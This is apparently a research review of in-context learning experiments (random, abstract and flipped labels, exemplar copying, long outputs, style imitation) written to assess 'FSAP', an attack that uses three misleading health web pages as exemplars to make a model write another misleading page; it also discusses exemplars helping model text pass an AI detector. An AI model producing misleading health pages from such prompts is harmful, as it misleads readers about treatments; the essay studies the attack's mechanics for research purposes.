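Ma and colleagues also tested cases where the names and the examples conflicted. For instance, the depth of a beam affects how far it bends much more than its width does, so they wrote examples with the two roles reversed. They scored predictions from +1, for following the real formula, to −1, for following the reversed one. After five reversed examples, the median score across 12 such tasks was −0.86 with neutral names and −0.24 with the real names. The names strongly affected Gemini 3 Flash's predictions but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's. In four of the five models, the shift towards the examples was consistent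 with Bayesian updating from a prior set by the names.

Even correct examples can make a model less accurate. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 scientific problems that it could often solve by recalling a formula. In economics, its accuracy fell from 88% with no examples to 76% with one and 73% with ten, although the same formula had generated the examples. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes interpolated between the examples instead of using the formula. In geoscience, where it had often misapplied the formula, ten examples raised its accuracy from 55% to 69%.

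When a model sees only two examples, its expectations can determine most of the curve it predicts. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) gave GPT-4o two points on a curve and had it predict many others in separate prompts. The answers still formed coherent curves. When the curve was bell-shaped, the model often treated the two points as lying on opposite sides of the peak, though nothing in the examples required this. In related tests on several models, naming the right family of functions improved the fit, and naming a wrong one made it worse.

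If documents are at all like these numerical tasks, an attack with three exemplars depends heavily on the model's prior for what a page about a treatment contains.

### Unfamiliar functions

Five examples can be enough if the function is simple. In another of their tests, Jang and colleagues found that accuracy on a directly observable relation rose from about zero with no examples to 100% with five. The other five functions required the model to work out hidden quantities from the inputs and combine them non-linearly. Accuracy on these averaged about 11% with five examples and 14% with twenty.

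*Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026) reports that models predicted molecular weight nearly perfectly, but did so through shortcuts. When the researchers applied a non-linear transformation to the target, the models' accuracy dropped more than that of conventional methods. In the structural-mechanics tests of *OraclePhys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 with 32 worked examples did about as well as a simple formula. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 structures scored 0.30 higher than Opus.

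Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested language models on functions defined by tiny computer programs. Each program turned one string of zeros and ones into another, and the models had to predict its output for a new input. For comparison, they listed every program up to a certain length and calculated the exact Bayesian prediction, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. This prediction was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. Across runs of many models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, accuracy after eight examples averaged 62% and reached 92% in the best runs.

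The reference had an unfair advantage because it started with the set of possible programs, while the prompt stated only that some fixed program had produced the examples. The models' errors are more informative than this comparison. Of the wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output in the prompt, and this share rose to 70% by the eighth example. As examples were added, the models also went from right to wrong about half as often as from wrong to right. Since the examples contained no noise, a Bayesian learner would never abandon a correct answer once every program it had not ruled out gave that answer.

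In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues also found that even the strongest reasoning models they tested could not reliably use new patterns from the prompt. Agents can avoid some of these failures by testing candidate rules, as in the ARC puzzles, but no program could check whether a misleading page follows the right rule.

### One value or many

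The successes in regression are good evidence that language models can fit unfamiliar functions, but the answers in those tests are short numbers that researchers can score exactly. Lei and Cooper found that accuracy can suffer when one answer has to contain many values. They compared separate prompts for each point with a single prompt in which the model wrote all its predictions in a row, so that each prediction also depended on the ones before it. The single prompt produced curves that were more coherent but less faithful to the original examples and less influenced by the prompt's wording.

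## What do the exemplars tell the model?

Most of the regression tests used functions that the models couldn't have known beforehand, but with an ordinary few-shot prompt, a model often already knows a lot about the task. Four labelled film reviews may teach it how to label reviews, or they may only show it that labelling reviews is the task. The answers usually look the same either way, so researchers tell the two apart by altering the labels.

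### One prompt, four sets of labels

Suppose a prompt contains four short film reviews with labels, followed by a fifth review, "Best film of the year", for the model to label. The table gives four versions of the labels, and its last two rows give the answers of two imaginary models. One can already distinguish positive from negative reviews but ignores which label goes with which exemplar. The other has no prior meaning for the label words and relies entirely on the pairings.

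| | True | Shuffled | Abstract | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | B | negative |
| I wanted my money back | negative | negative | A | positive |
| The jokes still make me laugh | positive | positive | B | negative |
| Dull, and far too long | negative | positive | A | positive |
| **Answer from prior knowledge alone** | positive | positive | a guess | positive |
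| **Answer from the pairings alone** | positive | a guess | B | negative |

With true labels, both models answer correctly, so this case doesn't distinguish them. Shuffling makes half the labels wrong, which removes the information in the pairings but keeps the reviews, the label words and the layout. If a model still does well, it must have learned to label reviews in training. Abstract labels replace the category names with symbols, so the model has to infer each symbol's meaning from the pairings. Flipped labels make the pairings contradict what the model learned in training.

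Abstract labels don't entirely remove the influence of prior knowledge. In the table, both reviews labelled B have six words and both labelled A have five, so the exemplars fit a rule about length as well as they fit a rule about sentiment. "Best film of the year" has five words, so the length rule gives A and the sentiment rule gives B. A model that answers B has learned from the prompt which symbol stands for praise, but its tendency to sort reviews by sentiment rather than length comes from training.

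### What random labels showed

Min and colleagues ran the random-label test in a 2022 study, which Bigdeli and colleagues cite. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Prompts normally had 16 exemplars.

The experiments got answers from each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the review, while the channel method picks the label that makes the review most probable.

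Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In most cases, models still did much better with randomly labeled exemplars than with none, so something other than the correct labels must have been helping.

To find out which parts of the exemplars help, Min and colleagues kept the labels random and changed other parts. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of news text lowered scores by another 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. Replacing the set of labels with random English words (such as "unanimity" and "wave" instead of "positive" and "neutral") lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. When they removed the pairing format by listing only the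 inputs or only the labels, the exemplars were about as useful as none, or worse.

The format of the exemplars could provide much of their benefit by itself. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on in-context learning, kept 95% of its classification gain from exemplars when they were unrelated sentences paired with random labels from the correct label set.

Four exemplars already helped a lot, and scores rose little beyond eight, whether the labels were correct or random. If the models were learning a mapping from inputs to labels, one would expect a few more examples to make a big difference, as they usually do in ordinary supervised training with so little data. Min and colleagues suggest that a model needs many examples mainly to learn which input goes with which label, while a few are enough to show the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

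This is good evidence that models copy the exemplars' format and adapt to their kind of text, and it counts against the claim that models learn the mapping. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the mapping in the exemplars. The models did learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the format and the text.

Random labels are a weaker test than they seem, though, because in a two-label task about half of them are correct by chance, so the evidence for the true mapping and for its reverse roughly cancels out. A Bayesian predictor with a strong prior for the true mapping would also barely react to them.

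Labels that are always wrong don't cancel out. With these labels, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. We would most expect labels to matter for GPT-J in classification, because MetaICL's extra training seems to have made it less sensitive to how inputs and labels are paired, and the wrong answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions have little in common for a model to learn. Random labels also lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one financial news dataset, so the small average effects hide some large ones.

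Correct labels don't guarantee good answers. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) altered the inputs of some exemplars while keeping the mapping, the set of labels and the order the same. The altered exemplars were still correct, but they could lead models to wrong answers.

Bigdeli and colleagues cite Min and colleagues a second time, for the claim that exemplars from the same task improve the quality of generated text and keep it on topic. Min and colleagues only guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary for generated text too, and noted that this is hard to test. Replacing a paragraph with a random one changes both its relation to the input and the kind of text in the prompt, whereas a swapped label still comes from the same set of labels.

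### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, argued that in-context learning combines two abilities, task recognition and task learning, and that Min and colleagues had mostly tested models and prompts in which only one is strong. In task recognition, a model treats the inputs and labels as two separate lists and relies on pre-training for the mapping, so changing which label goes with which input doesn't affect its answer. In task learning, it learns the mapping from the pairs.

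On 16 classification datasets, they measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels. For the abstract version, they removed any wording that described the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They also randomly reassigned these labels to classes for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to be associated with negative sentiment. The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

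Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models got larger and the prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight exemplars, beat guessing by about 10 points. Accuracy with abstract labels was mostly lower than with random labels for small models or short prompts, but it rose steeply with both model size and the number of exemplars. With 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true labels. The largest LLaMA model improved too but remained behind.

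The 2022 result best describes small models and short prompts. The advantage of correct labels over random ones grew with model size and the number of exemplars. Models also learned abstract labels more readily for sentiment than for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Pan and colleagues note that a model "learning" new symbols may be connecting them to concepts it already has, which they say one could regard as an advanced form of recognition. The film reviews show why this is hard to rule out, since a model must be biased towards sentiment over word count before it can learn anything useful from the abstract labels.

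*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that the two tests measure different things. The researchers applied both tests to copies of models saved at different points in pre-training. Accuracy on one test often rose while accuracy on the other fell. For some models, this happened in more than half of the intervals between successive copies.

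### When the exemplars contradict the labels

Flipping the exemplars' labels tests how much a model relies on prior knowledge when the exemplars contradict it. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that only very large models could learn to follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Without exemplars, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified the sentiment of reviews with more than 90% accuracy. With eight flipped exemplars, its accuracy fell to about 48%. It therefore followed the flipped rule about half the time, which is no better than chance.

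The prompts also instructed the model to classify the sentiment, so the flipped exemplars contradicted both the instruction and the meaning of the words. The paper's headline figure is that the models overrode the meaning of the labels exactly 0% of the time. This figure is less informative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model 12 exemplars and recorded its margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the exemplars minus that of the other label. They ran every prompt once with meaningful labels and once with the same labels exchanged. If R is the part of the margin that follows the exemplars and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

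margin with natural labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P

R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. For Qwen3-4B, the natural margin was 5.4 and R was about 2.9, so P was about 2.5 and the exchanged margin was only about 0.3. These margins correspond to odds of 220 to 1 with natural labels and 1.4 to 1 with exchanged labels. R and P were about equal in the other models too, so their margins were close to zero with exchanged labels. A near-even score on exchanged labels can therefore occur even when the exemplars have a strong influence, because an equally strong prior cancels it.

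### Where this happens in the network

If recognition and learning are different abilities, they might depend on different parts of the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one or the other. Each head adds a vector to the model's internal state, and each label corresponds to a direction in the same space. The directions for the labels "positive" and "negative" define a plane. A head gets a high recognition score if a large part of its output lies in this plane, whichever label it points towards. It gets a high learning score if most of the output within the plane points away from the wrong label and towards the right one.

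The researchers then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score and tested the effect on eight-exemplar prompts from seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, most answers were still allowed labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The recognition heads also overlapped strongly with induction heads, which suggests that matching and copying mainly help a model identify the possible answers.

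The researchers also changed the prompts. Scrambling the letters of the exemplar texts left no mapping to learn, and disabling the learning heads then made little difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, disabling the recognition heads mattered much less, but disabling the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

The names of the heads go slightly beyond what the scores can show. A "learning" head only has to favour the correct label, which it could do using knowledge from pre-training. These heads also attend mostly to the new input rather than the exemplars. The test with arbitrary labels partly addresses this concern, since pre-training can't supply the meaning of an arbitrary label. Still, the evidence that some heads list the options and others choose between them is stronger than the evidence that the second group learned from the prompt how to choose.

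The learning heads mattered more when the model had to write something. The researchers took the heads' outputs from few-shot prompts and added them to the model's activations on prompts without exemplars. In classification, the recognition heads' outputs restored most of the lost accuracy. When the task was to write a film review of up to 30 words with a requested sentiment, the learning heads' outputs led to the highest ratings from a language model judge. This makes sense because a writing task has no short list of labels to recognise, but web pages are much longer than these reviews, so the result may not hold for them.

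Gao and Gao traced how a model handles labels that it must learn from the prompt, such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B take the class of each exemplar's sentence, such as praise or complaint, and write it into the vector for the label that follows. At the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to labels with a matching class and copy them. The model thus learns the mapping as a lookup table inside the prompt, but it relies on pre-training to sort sentences into classes.

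This lookup does depend on how sentences and labels are paired. In prompts with six exemplars, replacing one sentence with one from the other class, but keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The lookup also works poorly when no label appears twice. In such prompts, Qwen3-4B gave one of the labels only 10% of the time, although Llama-3.2-3B did so 67% of the time.

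### Copying the nearest exemplar

Even when a model uses the pairings, it may be reusing the most similar exemplar rather than applying a rule. Most tests can't tell these apart because both give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which they don't. Here is a small prompt of the kind they used, with invented words:

```
small dov = dov-ek
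big tam = tam-or
one pel = pel-um
many rin = rin-ak
small one gos = gos-ek-um
small many lut = lut-ek-ak
big one zan = zan-or-um
big many fip =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each property, and the next three combine them. No line combines "big" and "many", so the model has to combine those endings itself to get "fip-or-ak". Copying the endings from the nearest exemplar, "big one zan", gives "fip-or-um", in which only the first ending is correct. The researchers drew new words and endings for every prompt, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer.

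They tested 17 models and compared the probabilities of these two answers. The copy was clearly more probable in six models, the form that follows the rule was clearly more probable in eight, and neither was clearly ahead in the other three. Size alone doesn't explain the split. Pythia-12B gave the copy 80% of the two answers' combined probability, whereas Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh of its size, gave it 9%. In two of the Pythia models that had given the copy the higher probability, deleting the nearest exemplar made the correct answer more probable, so that exemplar partly caused their errors.

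The models also ranked the correct form first more often than they produced it. Qwen3-8B always ranked it first among four options and wrote it unaided on 93% of prompts. OLMo-2-7B ranked it first on 69% but wrote it on only 30%.

The same gap appeared during OLMo-2-7B's training, when the model started to use the right part of the prompt long before it gave the right answer. The researchers measured each part's influence by blocking the model's attention to one part at a time. Early in training, the nearest exemplar's ending mattered more than the property named in the question. This reversed after roughly 340 to 630 billion tokens, but accuracy didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion, and the model didn't begin to write the correct form with any regularity until about 3.6 trillion.

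Training on suitable text can change the preference quickly. The researchers kept training SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that tended to copy, with 3% of the text replaced by synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for them. After 50 million tokens, the copy's share had fallen from 82% to nearly zero. But larger models trained on such documents did not reliably improve on other tasks that involve combining rules. Whether a model copies or follows a rule may thus depend on how closely the prompt resembles its training text. All 17 models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the test covers only one artificial task, so the proportions may be different for models used to write documents.

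### What to expect from three documents

In FSAP's cross-query variant, a model might take several things from the three misleading pages in its prompt. The experiments with labels suggest what these are, and each leads to a different prediction. (Whether findings about labels carry over to whole documents is a separate question.)

If the exemplars mainly show the format and the kind of text, the new page should resemble them in length, layout and tone. Replacing the three pages with accurate ones in the same style should then barely change the new page. Whether it is misleading would depend on the instruction, or on what the model would have written without the exemplars.

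If the model recognises a familiar task, such as "write a misleading health article", it matters that the pages are misleading. A few should be enough to identify the task, so ten pages should work little better than three. A written instruction should substitute well for the pages, since Min and colleagues suspect that instructions and exemplars play largely the same role. Recognition should fail if the pages follow a pattern absent from the training data.

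If the task-learning account is right, the model can learn an unfamiliar relation between questions and pages, and learns it better with more exemplars. Three is not many, since even eight were often too few for abstract labels in Pan and colleagues' tests, although larger models needed fewer. The lookup that Gao and Gao found would be little help either, because it works best when labels repeat, and here every page is different.

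A clean way to test whether the relation between question and page matters would be to keep each page with its own question and change only whether the page is accurate. Shuffling the pages among the questions, as one would shuffle labels, should also hurt performance if the relation matters. But it would put each page under a question it doesn't answer, and the model might then write an off-topic page.

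In the same-query variant, the three questions are identical, so shuffling would change only the order of the pages. There is no mapping to learn by Pan and colleagues' definition, so anything the model gains from the exemplars must come from the pages.

If the model is copying, the new page should borrow most from the exemplar closest to the target question, and removing that exemplar should change the page more than removing another. In the cross-query variant, copying would produce something like "fip-or-um", a page that names the right treatment but repeats claims about a different one.

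## Does the account hold for whole documents?

Most of the experiments so far required only a short answer, such as a label, a number or an invented word, but in FSAP the model has to write a web page. There is less evidence about long outputs, and it mostly comes from summaries, emails and reviews.

### What changes when the output is long

Thousands of different pages could follow three misleading ones, so the exemplars can at most indicate what kind of page should come next.

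A fair test is therefore whether the new page has the properties, possibly many, that the exemplars share. Three misleading pages might all run to about 600 words, open with a patient's story, sound confident and recommend a useless remedy. A model could match the length, opening and tone but recommend something else.

No single score covers all of this. ROUGE-L, a common one, measures how many words of a human-written reference text reappear in the same order, so a good page in different words gets a low score. The alternative is to measure one property at a time, using a function that turns a text into a number, such as its word count, and to compare the model's outputs with the exemplars on that number.

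By the 500th word of a long output, the model is also conditioning on the 499 words it has already written, as well as the exemplars. If those words have slipped into the model's usual style, they are evidence for continuing in that style.

### Exemplars of exactly 17 tokens

Length is the easiest property to check. Do, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Context Learning*, had five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters summarise short chats. Each prompt contained five chats with their summaries but no instructions, so the models had to infer the task. In one test, every summary in the prompt was exactly 17 tokens long, counting each word or punctuation mark as a token. Fewer than 5% of the models' summaries had that length. The results were similar with three or ten examples.

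The 5% figure is better than it sounds, because hitting an exact length is hard. A writer who stopped after each token with probability 1/17 would average 17 tokens but write exactly 17 only about 2% of the time.

The two instruction-tuned models averaged 35 and 50 tokens, while the three base models, which had only pre-training, averaged 88, 272 and 281. In four of the five models the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so a minority of very long outputs probably raised the average.

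Some of the base models' outputs may have been too long even though the models had learned from the prompt. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that base models with five exemplars often finish their answer and then write more questions and answers. A base model that wrote a 17-token summary, then invented another chat and summarised that too, would have followed the prompt's pattern but exceeded the target length. This explanation is less likely for the instruction-tuned models, which still wrote two or three times too much.

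Do and colleagues also chose exemplars to which ChatGPT had given perfect scores for a particular quality. Between 35% and 96% of the models' summaries then got a perfect score for relevance, but only 4% to 40% did for informativeness. The model with the highest scores had copied out the chat. These results are harder to interpret than those for length, because a weak model can notice what is good about five perfect summaries and still be unable to write one.

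When the researchers added a sentence telling an instruction-tuned Mistral model which property to maintain, its summaries mostly improved, especially in length. So the model could control length better than it had with the exemplars alone, but it hadn't picked up the constraint from them.

They then automated this. Their method calculates the usual number of words and sentences in a set of sample outputs, has the model describe the qualities those outputs should have, and adds the most useful of these guidelines to the prompt. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for chat summaries.

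| Prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Three exemplars | 27.1 | 22.2 |
| Guidelines, no exemplars | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Guidelines and three exemplars | 30.7 | 31.5 |

For both models, guidelines without exemplars beat exemplars without guidelines. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the guidelines drew on up to 50 sample outputs. But in a test on news summaries, the guidelines came only from the exemplars already in the prompt, and Mistral's score still rose from 17.6 to 19.9. The exemplars contained useful information that the model did not fully use until it was written out as guidelines.

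Adding more exemplars raised the overall scores, but this mostly made up for the drop that the first three had caused. On news summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 20.1 with no exemplars, 14.5 with three and 20.6 with ten. On simplifying Wikipedia pages, it scored 45.1 with none, 33.7 with three and 44.0 with fifty.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested much longer prompts on Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Summarisation scores rose at first as the number of exemplars grew, then fell as the exemplars filled the context. Four methods of choosing 64 exemplars showed no significant gain over random choice in any of 36 summarisation comparisons.

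### A proof that exemplars are not enough

Do and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation. Let P_T(x) be the probability of a text x in the task, and P_M(x) the probability that the model gives it before seeing any exemplars. They assume that these two probabilities differ for at least one text, and that P_T and P_M give zero probability to the same texts. They prove that no set of exemplars D can make P_M(x | D) equal to P_T(x) for every x.

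The proof is by contradiction. Suppose conditioning on some D made P_M equal to P_T. Given D, the model assigns zero probability to anything that excludes D, so P_T must too. By the second assumption, the model must also have assigned zero probability to these things before conditioning. Then D was already certain, and conditioning on it changed nothing. So P_M and P_T were equal to begin with, which contradicts the first assumption.

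This result is much weaker than it seems, because it shows only that some text keeps a wrong probability, and the error could be as small as one in a billion. In the earlier example, where a list of nationalities had a prior of 0.01, the model's probability of "Polish" was 0.84 too low for the list task before any exemplars and less than 0.001 too low after five. The model's probabilities still don't match the task's exactly, as the theorem requires, but the difference is too small to notice.

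The proof also doesn't depend on D consisting of exemplars, and would work equally well if D were a written guideline. It therefore can't explain why guidelines helped where exemplars did not.

Do and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm the result, because that would mean checking every possible set of exemplars. (As evidence that ChatGPT doesn't capture every task, they asked it to prove a version of their own theorem, and it set out to prove a different statement.)

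They present the theorem as a correction to earlier theories, including the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. They say these theories assume that the model already matches the task, but Xie and colleagues assume that the model matches its whole training mixture, which includes the task's concept. If the model already matched the task, the exemplars would be unnecessary.

A better objection along the same lines is that a model may have learned the concept "short summary of a chat" without having a concept of a 17-token summary. In that case, the Bayesian account itself predicts that the model will infer the genre from the exemplars but not the exact length.

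Xie and colleagues' theorem is also weak for documents, because it covers a single output token and guarantees only that the right token is the most probable. Suppose that texts of some kind end after any given sentence with probability 0.4, so they average 2.5 sentences. A model that puts this probability at 0.1 still correctly ranks continuing above stopping, so it meets the theorem's standard after every sentence. But if it samples from its own probabilities, its texts will average ten sentences. A model therefore needs roughly the right probabilities to write documents of the right kind.

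### When the long text is the input

*Lost in the Passage* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied exemplars containing long passages. The main task was reading comprehension on TriviaQA. Each exemplar had a passage, a question and a short answer, and the model then had to answer a new question about a new passage. The researchers replaced parts of the exemplars with random tokens but did not change the new passage or question. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

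| Exemplars | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 74.4 |
| Four, with full passages | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Four, with passages removed | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Four, with meaningless passages a quarter as long | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| Four, with meaningless questions | 63.5 | 80.7 |
| Four, with meaningless answers | 64.2 | 7.3 |

Both models did better with short meaningless passages than with real ones. This shows only that the models didn't need to learn how an exemplar's passage relates to its answer, whereas Sun and colleagues conclude that models cannot learn this. A model that can already find answers in a passage gains nothing from four more demonstrations of this, and the prompt also contained instructions. The exemplars probably helped by showing the layout and the form of the answer, much as in Min and colleagues' tests with random labels. Llama 2 still needed some text in the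 passage's position, even if it was meaningless.

FSAP's pages are outputs, so their closest equivalent in Sun and colleagues' experiment is the answers rather than the passages, which are inputs. Meaningless answers did more harm than meaningless passages in both models. Llama 2's score fell almost to zero, presumably because it imitated the meaningless answers. If the result carries over to FSAP at all, it suggests that the pages in the prompt matter a great deal, so it gives no reason to think the attacker could replace the misleading pages with gibberish.

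Sun and colleagues also looked at the models' attention and found that the first token of the answer drew little on the exemplars' passages. This check is reasonable when the answer is a few words long, but we wouldn't learn much from it about a model writing a page.

The second task is a little closer to FSAP. The model had to write three plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice reading-comprehension question. Again, shortened or meaningless passages in the exemplars made little difference. With two exemplars, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 4.9 with full passages and 5.2 with meaningless ones a quarter as long. The score, out of 100, measures overlap with wrong answers that teachers wrote. The scores are low partly because each question has many good wrong answers, and small differences between scores mean little.

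### Imitating ordinary writers

In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested whether models can pick up a person's writing style from a few samples. They used texts by 400 people: 150 Enron employees, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 news writers. The texts averaged about 300 to 580 words. For each test, a model received five of a person's texts and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in that person's style.

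The researchers evaluated the generated texts in several ways. In attribution, a classifier trained on the authors' real texts picks the five most likely authors, and the model succeeds if the right one is among them. In verification, another classifier predicts whether the generated text and the real sixth text have the same author. The researchers also ran GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates, in percent, with no exemplars and with five.

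| | Attribution | Verification | Judged human by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 83.9 → 86.6 | 93.1 → 95.3 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Emails | 28.6 → 59.7 | 85.0 → 96.2 | 0.1 → 16.9 |
| Forum posts | 18.8 → 27.1 | 56.7 → 63.7 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Blogs | 17.2 → 39.4 | 8.2 → 19.4 | 0.1 → 0.5 |

The gain from exemplars matters more than the final figure. News articles that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the journalist's work passed verification 93% of the time. GPT-4o can't have imitated the journalist's style, so the classifier must have responded largely to the content, which came from the summary. Adding exemplars raised the pass rate for news by only two or three percentage points.

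The emails are the best evidence that exemplars convey something personal, since the attribution rate more than doubled. It still fell short of the 80% that the classifier achieved on the employees' real emails. On blogs, GPT-4o passed verification only 19.4% of the time.

Attribution and verification hardly changed when the researchers increased the number of samples from two to ten. The choice of samples mattered more. When all five samples were on the same topic as the target text, average attribution for emails across three models fell from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of a person's range. FSAP's same-query variant also draws all its exemplars from one topic, so those exemplars may help less with style than more varied pages would.

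GPTZero classified at least 99% of the real texts as human and almost all of GPT-4o's texts as machine-written, apart from some of the emails. With five exemplars, 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails and 20% of its news articles passed as human, compared with 2% and 0.4% without exemplars. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at spotting text from OpenAI's models, so the gap between the two models may be due more to the detector than to their writing. Such a bias would not explain Gemini's own gain as easily. Five exemplars can make a model's text look much less like its usual output, even if it still doesn't sound like the person being imitated.

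*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) casts doubt on the high verification scores for emails. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite another person's text in a target author's style, so the content gave no clue to the target. They applied six verification methods from forensic linguistics to the resulting emails, text messages and tweets. The methods mostly rejected the imitations, though least confidently for emails. Four kinds of prompt, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them, did about equally well. The imitations may have failed partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied, repeating words and phrases less than the real authors did.

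### Newer models

The three 2025 studies used models released between 2023 and 2025, some of them small for their time. More capable models might imitate more accurately.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The set-up was similar in size to FSAP's main runs. Each prompt contained three Amazon reviews of about 700 words by the same person, and the model had to write a review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. To give the models a good chance, the researchers chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles from more than 2,000.

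A network trained to recognise authors measured the distance between texts. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than 0.26 from the person's real reviews.

Three of the six models never succeeded, including GPT-5.2, whose reviews were on average 0.45 from the target's, further than a different person's would be. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but it had copied from the exemplars. With a simple prompt, its reviews had 743 exact sentence matches with the exemplars, compared with 58 between two sets of real reviews by the same people. A prompt that strongly warned against copying reduced the number only to 690.

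Newer models are not clearly better at this, and the best result came from copying, the mechanism that requires the least understanding of the exemplars. Similar copying in FSAP might help the attacker, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned how to write misleading pages.

Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, used three more recent models to write research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts in a particular person's style. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each result matched the style of the person's real text. For reviews by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average rating was 2.00 with no samples of the person's writing and 2.26 with four. It rose to 2.47 when the prompt also told the model to work out the person's style before writing. It reached 2.69 when the model first wrote a detailed profile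 of the person's writing habits, then revised its draft twice to fit the profile.

This agrees with Do and colleagues' finding that models use exemplars better when something makes the relevant properties explicit. But the profile could not replace the samples. Without the samples, word overlap with the real text was lower in all 27 comparisons, because a description of someone's habits leaves out most of their wording. The judge compared each text with only one real text, so its ratings may reflect similar content as well as similar style.

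Patel and colleagues also give an example of why perfect imitation is impossible. One researcher had written four abstracts without using "I" or "we", so the profile included an instruction to avoid them. But the researcher wrote "we propose" in the next abstract, so a model that had copied the samples' habits exactly would have got this wrong.

### Genre and individual style

In these studies, models picked up the kind of text in the exemplars much better than the details of a particular text or author. Three news stories were enough for GPT-3 to write another, and five chats with summaries were enough for small models to attempt summaries without an instruction. Models also picked up rough length, but they were poor at matching exact lengths and individual styles. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, short answers in the exemplars made models write much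 shorter stories. In *LittleLearner* (2026), a 5-billion-parameter model adjusted the length of its maths solutions to match the exemplars, but this didn't enable it to solve problems above primary-school level.

The Bayesian account can explain this by what the model learned in training. News stories, product reviews and chat summaries are common in training data, so a model has probably learned concepts for them, and a few exemplars only have to pick one out. It is much less likely to have learned a concept for a particular Enron employee. The account would also predict the better imitations reported in studies of famous authors and public figures, whose writing is probably in the training data.

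Most of the models that Gupta and Ishihara tested failed to reproduce a person's style, even though three reviews contain enough information about that style. The network they used can usually recognise an author from much less. Given one pair of reviews by the same person and one pair by different people, it rates the first pair as more alike about 96% of the time. The models' failure is therefore evidence against function recovery for documents, at least for features as subtle as personal style.

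The results count less against FSAP itself, because the attacker doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular, and three misleading pages from different websites have no personal style in common. They mostly share a genre, which models pick up easily. But the results weaken the suggestion that exemplars pass on the finer structure and rhetoric of human-written misleading pages. A model is more likely to write a health article of roughly the right length and tone, in something close to its own style.

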